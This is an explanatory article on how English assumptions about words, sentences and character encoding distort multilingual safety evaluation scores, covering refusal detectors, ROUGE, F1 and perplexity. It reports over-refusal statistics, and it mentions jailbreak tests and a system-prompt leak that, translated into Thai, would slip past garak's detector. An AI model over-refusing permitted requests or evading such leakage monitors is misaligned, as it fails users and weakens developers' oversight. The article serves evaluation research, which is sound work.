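# English assumptions about words, sentences and strings in AI safety evaluation tools

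## How a safety evaluation turns text into a score

A safety evaluation of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, measures how often the model produces harmful text on request and how often it refuses requests it should have answered. There are usually too many responses for people to read them all, so software scores them. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) sent 213,475 prompts in 60 languages to each model in their main comparison. An evaluation harness is a program that sends prompts to a model, collects the responses and computes scores. The detector is the part of the harness that labels each text, for example as a refusal or as harmful.

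Many text-handling steps in harnesses come from tools built for English. These tools split text into words at spaces, cut it into sentences at full stops, or search it for fixed phrases. Japanese, Thai and Chinese do not put spaces between words, and in Turkish or Korean a word can take a great many forms. A harness will usually process such text without reporting an error and return a percentage, but that percentage may not measure the same thing as the English one. Few researchers have audited safety tools directly for this problem, and much of the evidence comes from general language-processing tools.

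### One response, step by step

Suppose a harness sends a model a harmful request and the model replies "I cannot answer this question." *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of harmful requests with its own harness, divides this kind of evaluation into three stages: writing the test prompts, generating the responses and classifying them. In practice there are a few more steps, and most of them rely on assumptions about the language.

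An evaluation starts with a prompt, which outside English is usually a translation. Neuwinger and colleagues took 200 HarmBench requests, replaced the harmful phrases with placeholders, had a language model translate the rest, and then filled the placeholders in the target language. A comparison between languages then assumes that the Thai request means the same as the English one and reads like something a Thai speaker might write. Native or fluent speakers rated samples from the full dataset 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness, but they covered only 11 languages, which did not include Thai, Japanese, Korean or Turkish.

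Next the model generates its reply until it stops or reaches a limit. Harnesses measure that limit in subword tokens, the units a model reads and writes, often a piece of a word or character. Mazeika and colleagues set it at 512 after finding that the choice could change the share of successful attacks by up to 30% when a simple text search labelled the replies. Later limits are far higher. Neuwinger and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens, and *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) allowed 16,384 in its jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. A fixed limit is equivalent across languages only if a token holds about as much content in each, and tokenizers differ in fertility, the average number of subword tokens they use per word.

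The next step is to clean up the model's answer. The jailbreak harness in *Reducing the Safety Tax* deletes the model's hidden reasoning and passes at most 1,024 tokens of the visible answer to the detector, which adds a second limit after the first. Other clean-up steps try to make equivalent texts identical. NVIDIA documents an exact-match function that turns capitals into lower case, strips whitespace and punctuation, and collapses articles such as "the". Thai, Japanese and Chinese have no capital letters or articles, so the lower-casing and article steps have no effect on them. The function also leaves in place a kind of variation that matters in Japanese, where a writer can spell "already" as すでに or 既に. McCann (2020), in *fugashi, a Tool for Tokenizing Japanese in Python*, compares the trouble this causes to the trouble caused by spelling errors in English.

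Some detectors need the text in pieces, so the harness may now split it. Inspect, the harness of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), offers detectors with different requirements. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* lists a search for a fixed string anywhere in the response, a match at its beginning or end, a pattern search, a word-overlap score with an optional list of words to ignore, and grading by a second language model, called a judge model, that labels the response. The word-overlap score requires separate words, while the string search requires only characters, which must match exactly. A judge model needs no splitting, but it has to be competent in the response's language. Refusal and toxicity tests often have no correct answer stored with each prompt, and UK AISI's *Model Grading* recommends writing the labelling rule into the judge's instructions instead.

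The detector labels each response, and the harness averages the labels, but someone has to decide which responses count in the denominator. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four samples: one correct, one incorrect, one that crashed during scoring, and one where the grading model's verdict was unreadable. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, because only the first two count. Inspect also counts an empty reply from the tested model as a zero. In the part of their study that used 500 prompts from WildGuardMix, another safety dataset, Neuwinger and colleagues instead dropped empty replies, along with endless repetitions and echoes of the prompt, before judging.

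If 100 harmful requests draw 10 harmful answers and 15 endless repetitions, the attack success rate is 10% with the repetitions in the denominator and 11.8% without them. About 15% of all responses from Apertus-70B were excluded as repetitions, and the model looped on most prompts in Amharic. Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge that scores in such languages rest on fewer responses, and that these are not a random sample.

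### Four rates

The averages go by several names. As fractions, they are:

- Refusal rate: responses in which the model declines the request, divided by all scored responses.
- Over-refusal: harmless requests that the model refuses, divided by all scored harmless requests.
- Attack success rate: harmful requests that the detector counts as answered, divided by all scored harmful requests.
- Harm rate: responses that the detector labels harmful, divided by all scored responses, whatever the request was. If every prompt is harmful and the detector looks for harmful content, this equals the attack success rate.

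Mazeika and colleagues write the attack success rate as a formula:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

Here x_i is one of N test prompts, y is the harmful behaviour that the prompts are meant to elicit, and f_T(x_i) is the model's response of at most T tokens. The classifier c returns 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if not. Both T and c are part of the definition, so two harnesses with different token limits or different classifiers compute different quantities under the same name.

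Refusal and attack success rates don't have to add up to 100%. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) asks its judge model two separate yes/no questions, whether the assistant refused and whether it produced something harmful. A response can do both, by opening with a refusal and then supplying the harmful content, or neither, because it is off topic or gibberish.

The second case is a particular problem outside English. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. In several low-resource languages (those with little training data), it found low attack success without a matching rise in refusals. It attributes this to "robustness-by-failure", meaning that the models had not understood the request well enough to do harm. An evaluation that reported only attack success would have made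 these models look safer in those languages than in English.

Studies also define refusal differently. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark, counts a response as a refusal only when the model explicitly declines and provides nothing of substance. By that standard, GPT-4o refused 0.25% of the Thai questions, or one out of 400. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint test in ten languages by government AI institutes. It also defines the refusal rate by explicit refusals, but the annotators noticed that responses in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct no, which would be impolite. In Cantonese, models sometimes steered the user towards legal alternatives without ever declining. A detector that recognises only explicit refusals will produce a lower refusal rate in such languages even where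 the model withholds just as much.

A model may also answer a Thai prompt in English, or switch languages partway through. Vij and colleagues saw mixed-language output in every language they tested except English and French. A detector that searches for English refusal phrases could miss a refusal in Thai that it would catch in English, so its score would partly depend on the language of the reply. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) partly addresses this by separately reporting how often the output is in the expected language.

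### How writing systems mark words and sentences

The table shows the text a program receives for the sentence "I cannot answer this question" in six languages. The last column gives the number of pieces produced by whitespace tokenization, which treats every stretch of text between spaces as one word.

| Language | Sentence | Sentence-final mark | Pieces between spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | I cannot answer this question. | . | 5 |
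| Chinese | 我不能回答这个问题。 | 。 | 1 |
| Japanese | この質問には答えられません。 | 。 | 1 |
| Thai | ฉันตอบคำถามนี้ไม่ได้ | none | 1 |
| Turkish | Bu soruyu cevaplayamam. | . | 3 |
| Korean | 이 질문에 답할 수 없습니다. | . | 5 |

The Japanese sentence divides into eight units, with no spaces between them: この (this) 質問 (question) に (to) は (topic marker) 答え (answer) られ (can) ませ (polite ending) ん (not). The Japanese full stop, 。, is a different character from the English one, so a program that looks for "." will not find it. Splitting the verb into four parts is standard practice in Japanese software, and McCann compares it to splitting "looked" into "look" and "ed". He also warns that different dictionaries for the same program can give completely different results, so anyone who reports a count of Japanese words needs to name the program, the dictionary and its version.

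In Thai the same statement is ฉัน (I) ตอบ (answer) คำถาม (question) นี้ (this) ไม่ (not) ได้ (can). Thai writers put spaces between phrases, not between words, and normally end a sentence without any mark. Che, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Better UD Parsing*, had to handle this in a general grammar-analysis system. They found no explicit sentence delimiter in Thai Wikipedia, so they settled for treating every space as the end of a sentence. To find words, they started at the left, took the longest dictionary entry that fit, and repeated from where it ended. The results depend on what the dictionary contains. คำถาม, "question", is made up of คำ (word) and ถาม (ask), so if the dictionary lacks the compound, the method splits it into two words.

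Turkish uses spaces and full stops, but the way it builds words still causes problems. The sentence consists of bu (this), soru-yu (question, with an ending that marks the object) and cevap-la-ya-ma-m. The last word starts from the noun "answer", turns it into a verb, and adds "can", "not" and "I". Languages that build words by adding a chain of suffixes or prefixes to a stem, such as Turkish, Finnish and Swahili, are called agglutinative. "He cannot answer" is cevaplayamaz and "we cannot answer" is cevaplayamayız, so a search for the exact string cevaplayamam misses both. In English, "cannot answer" stays the same in all three. Korean also adds endings to words, so 질문에 is "question" plus an ending that means "to". The Korean sentence has the same number of pieces in the table as the English one, five, only by coincidence.

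Splitting Vietnamese text at spaces produces too many pieces instead of too few, because Vietnamese puts spaces inside words as well as between them, as in câu hỏi (question).

People who build multilingual text collections already know this. For *Multilingual Open Text Release 1*, Palen-Michel, Kim and Lignos (2022) collected news articles in 44 languages but divided the text into sentences and words for only some of them. They compared the collection's size with Wikipedia's by counting characters, because a word count depends on the quality of the tool that finds the words.

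### Two meanings of "tokenization"

Linguists and programmers have long used "tokenization" to mean finding the words in a text, and McCann and Che et al. use it that way. "Segmentation", which covers dividing text into words or sentences, is less ambiguous.

Since the arrival of large language models, "tokenization" has also meant cutting text into subword tokens. Before training a model, the developer fixes the list of possible tokens using statistics from a large body of text. Frequent strings become single tokens, and rarer ones are split into several, which can be as small as a character or part of one. Tokens need not match words in any language. "Cannot" may be one token, while a Thai word of the same length may be several.

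A harness can use both senses of "token" in a single run. The 512-token limit in HarmBench counts subword tokens. The word-overlap score in Inspect also measures "token overlap", but its tokens are words. A subword tokenizer accepts any string of characters, so it can process languages written without spaces. These languages are a problem for tools that need to find words, so even if a model reads Thai fluently, the program scoring it may not be able to identify Thai words.

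### Why two identical-looking strings can differ

String matching assigns a label by checking whether a text contains a fixed sequence of characters. This seems to avoid the question of what counts as a word, but it still depends on what counts as the same character. Computers store text as numbers, and Unicode is the international standard that assigns a number, called a code point, to each character of nearly every writing system. Unicode sometimes allows what a reader sees as one character to be stored in more than one way.

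A program that compares code points treats different forms of the same character as different strings. The letter é can be a single code point or an e followed by a separate accent. The apostrophe in "can't" can be straight or curly. Japanese text may contain full-width Latin letters (ＡＩ) alongside ordinary ones (AI). The vowel in the Thai syllable คำ can be one code point or a sequence of two that looks the same on screen.

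The usual remedy is normalization, which rewrites equivalent sequences in one standard form. Unicode defines several such forms. The common one, NFC, merges the two versions of é but not the two versions of the Thai vowel. A broader form, NFKC, also merges the Thai versions and replaces full-width letters with ordinary ones, but neither form changes the apostrophes.

Converting text to lower case can also create a mismatch, though never in English text. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* prints the code of Inspect's substring detector, which by default converts both the response and the target phrase to lower case and then searches the response for the target, with no normalization. Python, the language Inspect is written in, converts the Turkish capital İ to an i followed by a separate dot character. A response that begins with İsteğinizi ("your request") therefore does not match the target isteğinizi,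 although any Turkish reader would call them the same word.

### Thai and English scores for the same model

The results of Neuwinger and colleagues show what is at stake. These are their figures for two openly downloadable models, with a judge model as the detector throughout:

| Model and measure | English | Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, attack success, HarmBench prompts | 0.2% | 12.2% |
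| Olmo-3.1-32B, attack success, WildGuardMix prompts | 4.1% | 11.0% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, over-refusal, HarmBench-based prompts | 11.7% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, attack success, HarmBench prompts | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, attack success, WildGuardMix prompts | 11.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, over-refusal, HarmBench-based prompts | 0.7% | 3.8% |

Olmo looks much less safe in Thai, while Llama looks safer. The same judge labelled both, so a judge that was simply too harsh or too lenient on all Thai text could not by itself have produced these opposite shifts. The over-refusal figures fit the same pattern, since Olmo refuses less of everything in Thai and Llama refuses more. The shifts therefore seem to reflect a real difference in how the models behave.

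It is not conclusive, because a judge's errors can depend on the kind of text it reads, and the two models may write quite different Thai. Two judges from another model family found the same direction for the study's main results on a subsample of 5,000 responses, which supports the direction of those results more than their size. In the joint test that Vij and colleagues describe, which used other models and a different judge, the judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese labels. That is more than Olmo's 12-point gap between English and Thai on the HarmBench prompts, although disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel in an average. An older harness that uses an English phrase list instead of a judge would add problems with spacing, word endings and character codes.

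So when a safety score is worse in Thai than in English, has the model changed, or the measurement?

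## What counts as a word

A nearly perfect answer can fail completely on word-overlap F1, a common score, because of how a program splits text into words. Inspect and many other harnesses offer this score, which compares a model's answer with a stored correct answer (the gold answer) and gives partial credit for the words they share. Programs that compute it often find the words by splitting the text at whitespace, a method called whitespace tokenization.

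The score combines two fractions:

- Precision (P): shared words divided by all words in the model's answer.
- Recall (R): shared words divided by all words in the gold answer.

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the gold answer is "Peking University" and the model answers "at Peking University". Two of the three words in the model's answer match, so precision is 2/3. The model's answer contains both gold words, so recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

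In Chinese, the gold answer is 北京大学 and the model's answer is 在北京大学. Neither contains a space, so each counts as one word. The two words differ, so F1 is 0. A program that can find Chinese words splits the model's answer into 在 (at) and 北京大学, which gives P = 1/2, R = 1 and F1 = 0.67. If the program compares characters instead of words, four of the five characters in the model's answer match, and F1 is 0.89.

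When an answer contains everything in the gold answer plus k extra units, F1 = 2g / (2g + k), where g is the number of units in the gold answer. One extra unit therefore lowers F1 less when the gold answer has more units, and the number of units depends on how the program splits the text. The table applies this formula to "at" plus the name of a university in four languages. The fifth column assumes a program that finds words and also cuts off the ending that means "at".

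| Language | Gold answer | Model's answer | F1, spaces | F1, words and endings | F1, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Peking University | at Peking University | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Chinese | 北京大学 | 在北京大学 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Korean | 서울대학교 | 서울대학교에서 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Turkish | Ankara Üniversitesi | Ankara Üniversitesinde | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Turkish puts spaces between words, but the answer still loses half its score because the suffix -nde makes a matching word count as a different one. Korean also uses spaces, but this name is a single word, so adding the ending 에서 leaves no matching word and the answer scores zero.

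### The same Chinese answers, scored twice

Engländer, Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *M2QA*, measured the size of this error on real model output. They tested ordinary reading comprehension, with no safety content, on models that are now old. The test has 13,500 questions about product reviews, news and creative writing in German, Turkish and Chinese, with 1,500 for each combination of language and text type. Crowdworkers wrote the questions in their first language, about texts originally written in that language. For each passage, they wrote three questions that it answers and two that it does not. A model has to copy out the shortest stretch of text that answers the question, or reply that there is no answer.

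The scoring script came from SQuAD 2.0, an English test of the same design, and splits at spaces. Engländer and colleagues first used it for all three languages. They then scored the same Chinese answers again after splitting them with jieba, a word segmenter for Chinese. These are the F1 scores of Llama 3 8B on the questions that have an answer:

| Type of text | German, spaces | Chinese, spaces | Chinese, jieba |
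|---|---|---|---|
| News | 55.41 | 33.50 | 48.49 |
| Product reviews | 45.19 | 27.52 | 43.07 |
| Creative writing | 44.98 | 36.61 | 51.35 |

The model's answers are the same in the last two columns, so the difference of about 15 points comes entirely from the scoring. On news, the German lead shrinks from 21.9 points to 6.9. On reviews the lead nearly disappears, and on creative writing Chinese moves ahead.

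The German questions are about different texts, so comparing Chinese with German is less reliable than comparing the two Chinese columns. Exact match, the share of answers identical to the gold answer, offers a rough check because it needs no word boundaries. On reviews, Llama 3 scored 24.6% in German and 23.3% in Chinese, and on creative writing it scored 24.3% in German and 33.3% in Chinese. These results fit the jieba scores better than the original scores. On news, however, it scored much higher in German (37.4%) than in Chinese (21.0%).

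The results for Aya 23, a multilingual model, show that the original script was not measuring partial overlap. The script treated each answer as a single word, so F1 gave no partial credit and matched the exact-match score, at 35.44 on Chinese creative writing and 26.74 on reviews.

The error also distorted comparisons between models. Averaged over the three types of text, Aya 23 led an older version of GPT-3.5 by 15.7 points in Chinese under the original script and by only 4.6 with jieba. Most of the change came from the news articles, which, unlike the other Chinese texts, contain spaces. GPT-3.5 gained 28 points there and Aya 23 gained 5. GPT-3.5 may have left out the spaces when it copied its answers, which would have kept its pieces from matching the gold ones.

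At least one of the paper's conclusions depends on the scoring script. Since 40% of the questions have no answer, a program that always replies "no answer" scores 40. Engländer and colleagues write that only two models beat this in Chinese, but two more do when scored with jieba, according to their own results. The older GPT-3.5 rises from 34.6 to about 48, and Llama 3 from 31.3 to just over 40.

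But some of the Chinese deficit was real. XLM-R, a smaller model that Engländer and colleagues had trained on English SQuAD, had learned to return text with a space on either side. In Chinese text without spaces, it either found no answer or returned the whole passage. It got one out of 900 creative-writing answers exactly right, and jieba scoring raised its F1 only from 0.11 to 8.78. When Engländer and colleagues put spaces between the words in the passages themselves, F1 rose to 25.24. On the news articles, doing the same lowered F1 from 41.03 to 28.36. Both the scoring script and the model relied on English-style spacing, so changing the script could fix only the scoring.

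Engländer and colleagues did not rescore the Turkish answers. The suffix problem may be mild in their test, because the model copies from the passage and usually gets the right ending with it. A chatbot that writes its own sentence will use the ending that sentence needs, so it would more often lose the points shown in the table of university names.

### ROUGE deletes most of the world's letters

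ROUGE is a family of overlap scores designed for judging summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

Google's rouge-score package is a common way to compute ROUGE scores, but its default tokenizer removes every character outside ASCII, the basic set of unaccented Latin letters, digits and punctuation. It therefore fails on Japanese even when spaces separate the words. The documentation of *紅 (kurenai)*, a replacement package for Japanese from July 2026, gives the example of comparing いぬ ねこ ("dog cat") with itself, for which rouge-score returns a precision, recall and F1 of 0 because no characters are left to compare. The latest version of rouge-score, *0.1.2*, dates from July 2022.

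Other packages have copied the rule. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmeval.metrics.rouge* has a line that converts text to lower case and replaces everything except a to z and 0 to 9 with spaces. OpenMMLab applies this line to English and has a separate tokenizer for Chinese. Unless the user chooses a tokenizer, the program picks one based on the language of the first response and uses it for the rest. If the first response to a set of Chinese prompts is in English, the program may delete the Chinese from all the others. TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score* documents the same deletion by default in a package that imitates Google's, though users can supply their own tokenizer.

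This rule also removes Thai, Korean, Arabic, Hindi and Russian text, whether or not the language puts spaces between words. A column of zeros at least makes the problem easier to notice. In the Hugging Face forum thread *ROUGE score problem*, a user asks about a result with 0 for every ROUGE variant, and someone replies that the tokenizer is to blame.

In Turkish the damage is harder to notice, because only some letters go missing. Suç (crime) becomes su (water), and değil (not) breaks into de (also) and il (province). Two identical Turkish texts still get a perfect score, since both lose the same letters, but two different texts can match on words that neither contains.

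This affects safety evaluation mainly through TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. In the version where the model writes its own answer, ROUGE compares the response with every entry in the question's lists of true and false answers. The accuracy score counts a response as truthful if it matches a true answer more closely than any false one. A copy of the scoring code, *truthfulqa eval*, sets up rouge-score without choosing a tokenizer, so the default applies.

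If someone translated the questions and answers into Japanese and ran this code, almost every response would score 0 against both the true and the false answers. The code counts a tie as untruthful, so it would mark these responses untruthful regardless of their content. It would still keep digits and Latin letters, so a response containing "1969" could match a true answer with the same year. The final score would probably be a little above zero, which looks more like the result of a very untruthful model than of a broken program. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA avoids this problem because it uses the probabilities that the model gives to the listed answers.

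The default can reach other harnesses too. Hugging Face's ROUGE metric runs Google's code with its default tokenizer, according to a reply in the forum thread *Which tokenizer does "rouge" metric uses under the hood?*. *Scoring & Metrics*, a guide to the widely used open-source lm-evaluation-harness, explains that the harness looks in Hugging Face's collection for any metric it does not have itself.

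ROUGE has an option to strip word endings before matching, but only for English. It uses the Porter stemmer, which reduces "dogs" to "dog" and both "running" and "runs" to "run". Stemming raises the score of "The dog runs" against "The dogs are running" from 0.29, when only "the" matches, to 0.86. ROUGE has no such option for Turkish, where a word can have far more endings than in English.

### Dividing by the number of words

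Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. It is a measure of general language ability more than of safety, but it shows what happens when the number of words is in the denominator:

word perplexity = exp(−L / W)

L is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the whole text, and W is the number of words. lm-evaluation-harness reports word perplexity automatically for tasks that score whole texts this way. In its task for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, W is the number of pieces between spaces. The tool's *Task class* has a note that tasks with other word boundaries should replace the counting function. Anyone who adds a Chinese or Thai task has to know about the problem and replace the function.

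Suppose a model predicts the English sentence "I cannot answer this question" and its Chinese translation (我不能回答这个问题。) equally well, with L = −10 for each. The English sentence has five words, so its word perplexity is exp(2), or about 7.4. The Chinese sentence counts as one word, so its word perplexity is exp(10), or about 22,000.

The harness also reports byte perplexity, which divides by the number of bytes the text takes up in storage. This needs no word boundaries, but it still depends on the script. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese or Thai character takes three. The English and Chinese sentences happen to take 30 bytes each, while the Thai one takes 60. With the same L, byte perplexity would be 1.18 for Thai and 1.40 for English, so the model would look better at Thai. According to UK AISI's documentation, Inspect divides by subword tokens,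 which makes the result depend on the tokenizer. For a fair comparison, an evaluator can compare L itself across translations of the same text.

Some bias measures also rely on word counts. CRFM, the Stanford centre behind the harness HELM, documents one that counts how often a model mentions different demographic groups, and another that counts how often words for those groups appear with stereotyped terms. A program that splits text at spaces to count words would treat 她是医生 ("she is a doctor") as one unknown word. It would count neither "she" nor "doctor", so a model that produced heavily stereotyped Chinese could get a perfect score.

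### Rules that lose their meaning in translation

IFEval, an English test from 2023, gives models only instructions that a short program can check, such as writing at least 300 words or using no capital letters. It tests instruction-following, not safety, but the people who adapted it to other languages had to decide whether each rule still made sense. Developers of safety evaluation harnesses rarely document such a review.

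The developers of the Qwen 2.5 models translated 100 examples per language and removed the instructions that did not apply. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) went further for French, Spanish and Japanese, with a native speaker in charge of each. For Japanese, it removed the word-count instruction and all three letter-case instructions (all capitals, all lower case, and a set number of words in capitals), but kept the instruction to write a given number of sentences, which relies on finding where Japanese sentences end.

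They also added Japanese rules that have no English counterpart. A response may have to stay within a character limit, avoid one of the Japanese scripts, write all numbers in Chinese characters, or end every sentence in the polite form です or ます. Some of these rules were hard to follow. When told to avoid katakana, the script for most foreign loanwords, the eight models succeeded 14.3% of the time on average.

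These choices have a large effect on the apparent language gap. OpenAI's o1 scored 86.7 on the English test and 75.7 on the Japanese one. On the Japanese instructions that also exist in English, it scored 84.8, which reduces the gap from 11 points to about 2. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap falls from 11.1 points to 6.9. The failures on Japanese-specific instructions are real, but the results of Dussolle and colleagues do not support the conclusion that o1 follows ordinary instructions much worse in Japanese, which the two totals alone might suggest. The comparison on shared instructions is also inexact, because the English score still includes word counts and capitals.

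In *Marco-Bench-MIF*, which covers 30 languages, Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tried to adapt such rules instead of dropping them. They changed the capitalization instructions for Chinese and, for languages that don't use Latin letters, checked rules about how often a Latin letter should appear. Translators also often had to choose keywords by hand, because an instruction to use the word "sneaker" at least ten times, for example, requires a translation that a writer would naturally repeat.

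Scores on an adapted rule can be hard to interpret. Zeng and colleagues report that all models did 12–15% worse in Arabic than in Chinese on the letter-case tasks, and attribute this to the models' limited ability to handle different scripts. But neither language has capital letters, so the difference could just as well come from what the adapted instructions ask for in each language, or from how the checking program treats any Latin letters in the response.

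Zeng and colleagues also compared localized prompts with machine translations in five languages. According to the abstract, machine translation underestimates model performance by 7–22%, but most of the differences they describe in the results are smaller. The differences were minimal in Arabic and Chinese. In Yoruba, models followed every instruction in an average of 22.1% of localized prompts and 19.8% of machine-translated ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score was 7.1% lower with machine translation. The localized versions changed names, places and topics as well as the rules, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the word and letter rules.

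### Splitting by words or by characters

The obvious fix is to use a segmenter, a program that finds the words in a text. LangCheck, an open-source evaluation library, keeps Google's ROUGE code but replaces its tokenizer with MeCab or Janome for Japanese. For Chinese, it uses its own wrapper around HanLP by default. The kurenai package keeps Japanese characters instead of deleting them, but it works only on text that already has spaces between the words. Its developer plans to add segmentation later.

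Segmenters do not all draw the same boundaries, as McCann warned about Japanese dictionaries. One program may keep 北京大学 as a single name and another may split it into 北京 (Beijing) and 大学 (university), and both choices are defensible. The answer 在北京大学 scores 0.67 if the name is kept whole and 0.80, the same as in English, if it is split. Engländer and colleagues tried only jieba, so the 15-point correction for Llama 3 could have been somewhat larger or smaller with another program. LangCheck uses a HanLP model of about 40 MB by default because the alternatives take up more than 400 MB, which is a sensible reason but unrelated to how the model divides Chinese words.

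Comparing characters instead of words avoids disagreement over where words begin and end, because every program splits text into the same characters once it is in a standard form. Some multilingual versions of ROUGE split Chinese and Japanese into characters and other languages at spaces. lm-evaluation-harness includes chrF, which compares short sequences of characters in every language. This also helps with Turkish and Korean, because when two words differ only in their endings, most of the word still matches.

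But scoring by character also gives credit to wrong answers. If the gold answer is 北京大学 (Peking University) and the model answers 东京大学 (Tokyo University), three of the four characters match and F1 is 0.75. That is higher than the word score for the correct answer 在北京大学 when the segmenter keeps the name whole. In English, "Tokyo University" scores 0.5 against "Peking University", and the Chinese word score is 0 or 0.5, depending on the segmenter. Character scores therefore need a different pass mark from word scores.

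It may also need a different one for each language, because a Chinese character usually stands for a whole syllable with its own meaning and so holds much more than an English letter. "I cannot answer this question." has 30 characters including spaces and punctuation, and the Chinese version has 10. The length limits in M2QA give a broader comparison. Engländer and colleagues set them to cover 97% of the answers in XQuAD, an earlier test that asks translations of the same questions in each language. The limits were ten words for German, nine words for Turkish and 22 characters for Chinese.

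The same content can take more words in one language than in another. The average XQuAD answer has 2.98 words in German and 3.51 in Chinese. By the formula 2g / (2g + k), one extra word therefore lowers the score slightly less in Chinese, so part of Llama 3's higher jieba score in creative writing may arise because each Chinese word carries less content.

garak, an open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models, already uses characters to test whether an attacker can get a model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from the developer. Its refusal detectors rely on fixed phrases, but its detector for this test cuts the system prompt into all its overlapping four-character sequences and scores the response by the share of them it contains. If the whole response is an exact excerpt from the prompt, as can happen when a token limit cuts the response off, the score is 0.95.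 The documentation lists the detector as suitable for any language.

The garak check for leaked system prompts compares four-character sequences, so it will run in any language, but four characters are less than one average English word and about two Chinese words. Suppose the system prompt is "I cannot answer this question." and the model leaks it with "request" in place of "question". Then 20 of the prompt's 27 four-character sequences survive, and the score is 0.74. With the same change in Chinese, from 问题 to 请求, four of seven survive and the score is 0.57. A cut-off between those two values would catch the English leak and miss the Chinese one. By default garak also sets a minimum prompt length of 20 characters, which only the English sentence meets. Real system prompts are usually long enough to meet it, but rewording a phrase will still break a larger share of the sequences in Chinese.

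A model can also leak an English system prompt by translating it into Thai for a user. The attacker then learns everything in the prompt, but garak's score is close to 0 because the prompt and its translation share almost no sequences.

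## Recognising a refusal by fixed phrases

Many harnesses measure how often a model refuses by searching its responses for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". String matching is fast, takes little compute, and always gives the same label to the same text. It works fairly well in English because chatbots tend to refuse in a few set phrases, usually at the start of the response. In other languages, it can miss almost every refusal without producing an error.

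### Refusals, apologies and misunderstandings

A phrase list recognises wording, and very different responses can share the same wording. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked door without a key. The model might reply in any of these ways:

- "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." (a refusal)
- "I'm sorry, but I don't understand the question." (a failure to understand)
- "I'm sorry to hear you're locked out. First, check the windows." (an apology, then an answer)

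A list that contains "I'm sorry" marks all three as refusals.

Models also decline for different reasons. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 models to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Muslim or a disabled person, and gave them English classification tasks. A model might decline because it couldn't do the task, couldn't take on the persona, found the content inappropriate or lacked context, or it might give no specific reason. Their phrase list counts all of these as refusals. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time when asked to rate how offensive a text was, but that figure doesn't separate excess caution from requests for more context.

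Commercial tools define refusal differently. Arize's *Refusal* puts safety refusals, missing information, changes of subject and apologetic non-answers under one label. Strands Agents' *Refusal Evaluator* separates refusals from irrelevant responses, though it counts a suggestion to discuss something else as a refusal.

These distinctions matter more outside English. A model that is weak in Thai will misunderstand more Thai requests. If it apologises each time, a tool that searches for apologies will count those replies as refusals, and the model will look cautious.

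A change in the language of the replies can reverse the measured trend. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful Thai requests, 40 in English and 40 in Thai. A list of English refusal phrases detects only the 40 in English. A later version refuses 90, all in Thai, and the list detects none. The model has become safer and better at Thai, but its measured refusal rate has fallen from 40% to 0.

### Where the phrases come from

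*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites a series of earlier papers for the method of recognising a refusal by fixed phrases. One of them, by Zou and colleagues (2023), introduced AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions for testing attacks on chatbots. Wang and colleagues' list has 13 entries, including "I apologize", "As an AI" and "I'm unable to". Four pairs of entries differ only in a contraction, such as "I cannot" and "I can't", so the list contains nine distinct phrases.

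More recent studies still use lists of English phrases. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2025) used one, as did *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026). This was reasonable because all three studies tested models in English, but it causes problems when someone translates the prompts and keeps the English list.

Even in English, a list of refusal phrases can go out of date. "As an AI language model" was typical of early ChatGPT, but a newer model may never write it. Future AGI's *Is Refusal*, the documentation of a commercial phrase detector, warns that the tool will under-report refusals if a model's wording drifts from the list. The security company F5 lets customers add their own phrases to its detector, and gives the example of a model that refuses by writing only "[no]".

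### At the start or anywhere

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues convert each response to lower case, remove any spaces at the beginning, and check whether it starts with one of their phrases. Other detectors, including the one used by Si and colleagues, search the whole response. This suits Si and colleagues' models, which were trained to reflect on a request before refusing it. One of their examples begins with a remark about how challenging problems with pets can be, then apologises and refuses, so checking only the start would miss the refusal.

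Searching the whole response for a refusal phrase, instead of only the beginning, produces more false matches. Kashif and colleagues searched for "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm not able" anywhere in the response, and checked the matches in one of their two datasets by hand. All 54 responses that began with one of these phrases were refusals. Of the 13 with a phrase later on, nine were refusals and four were real answers.

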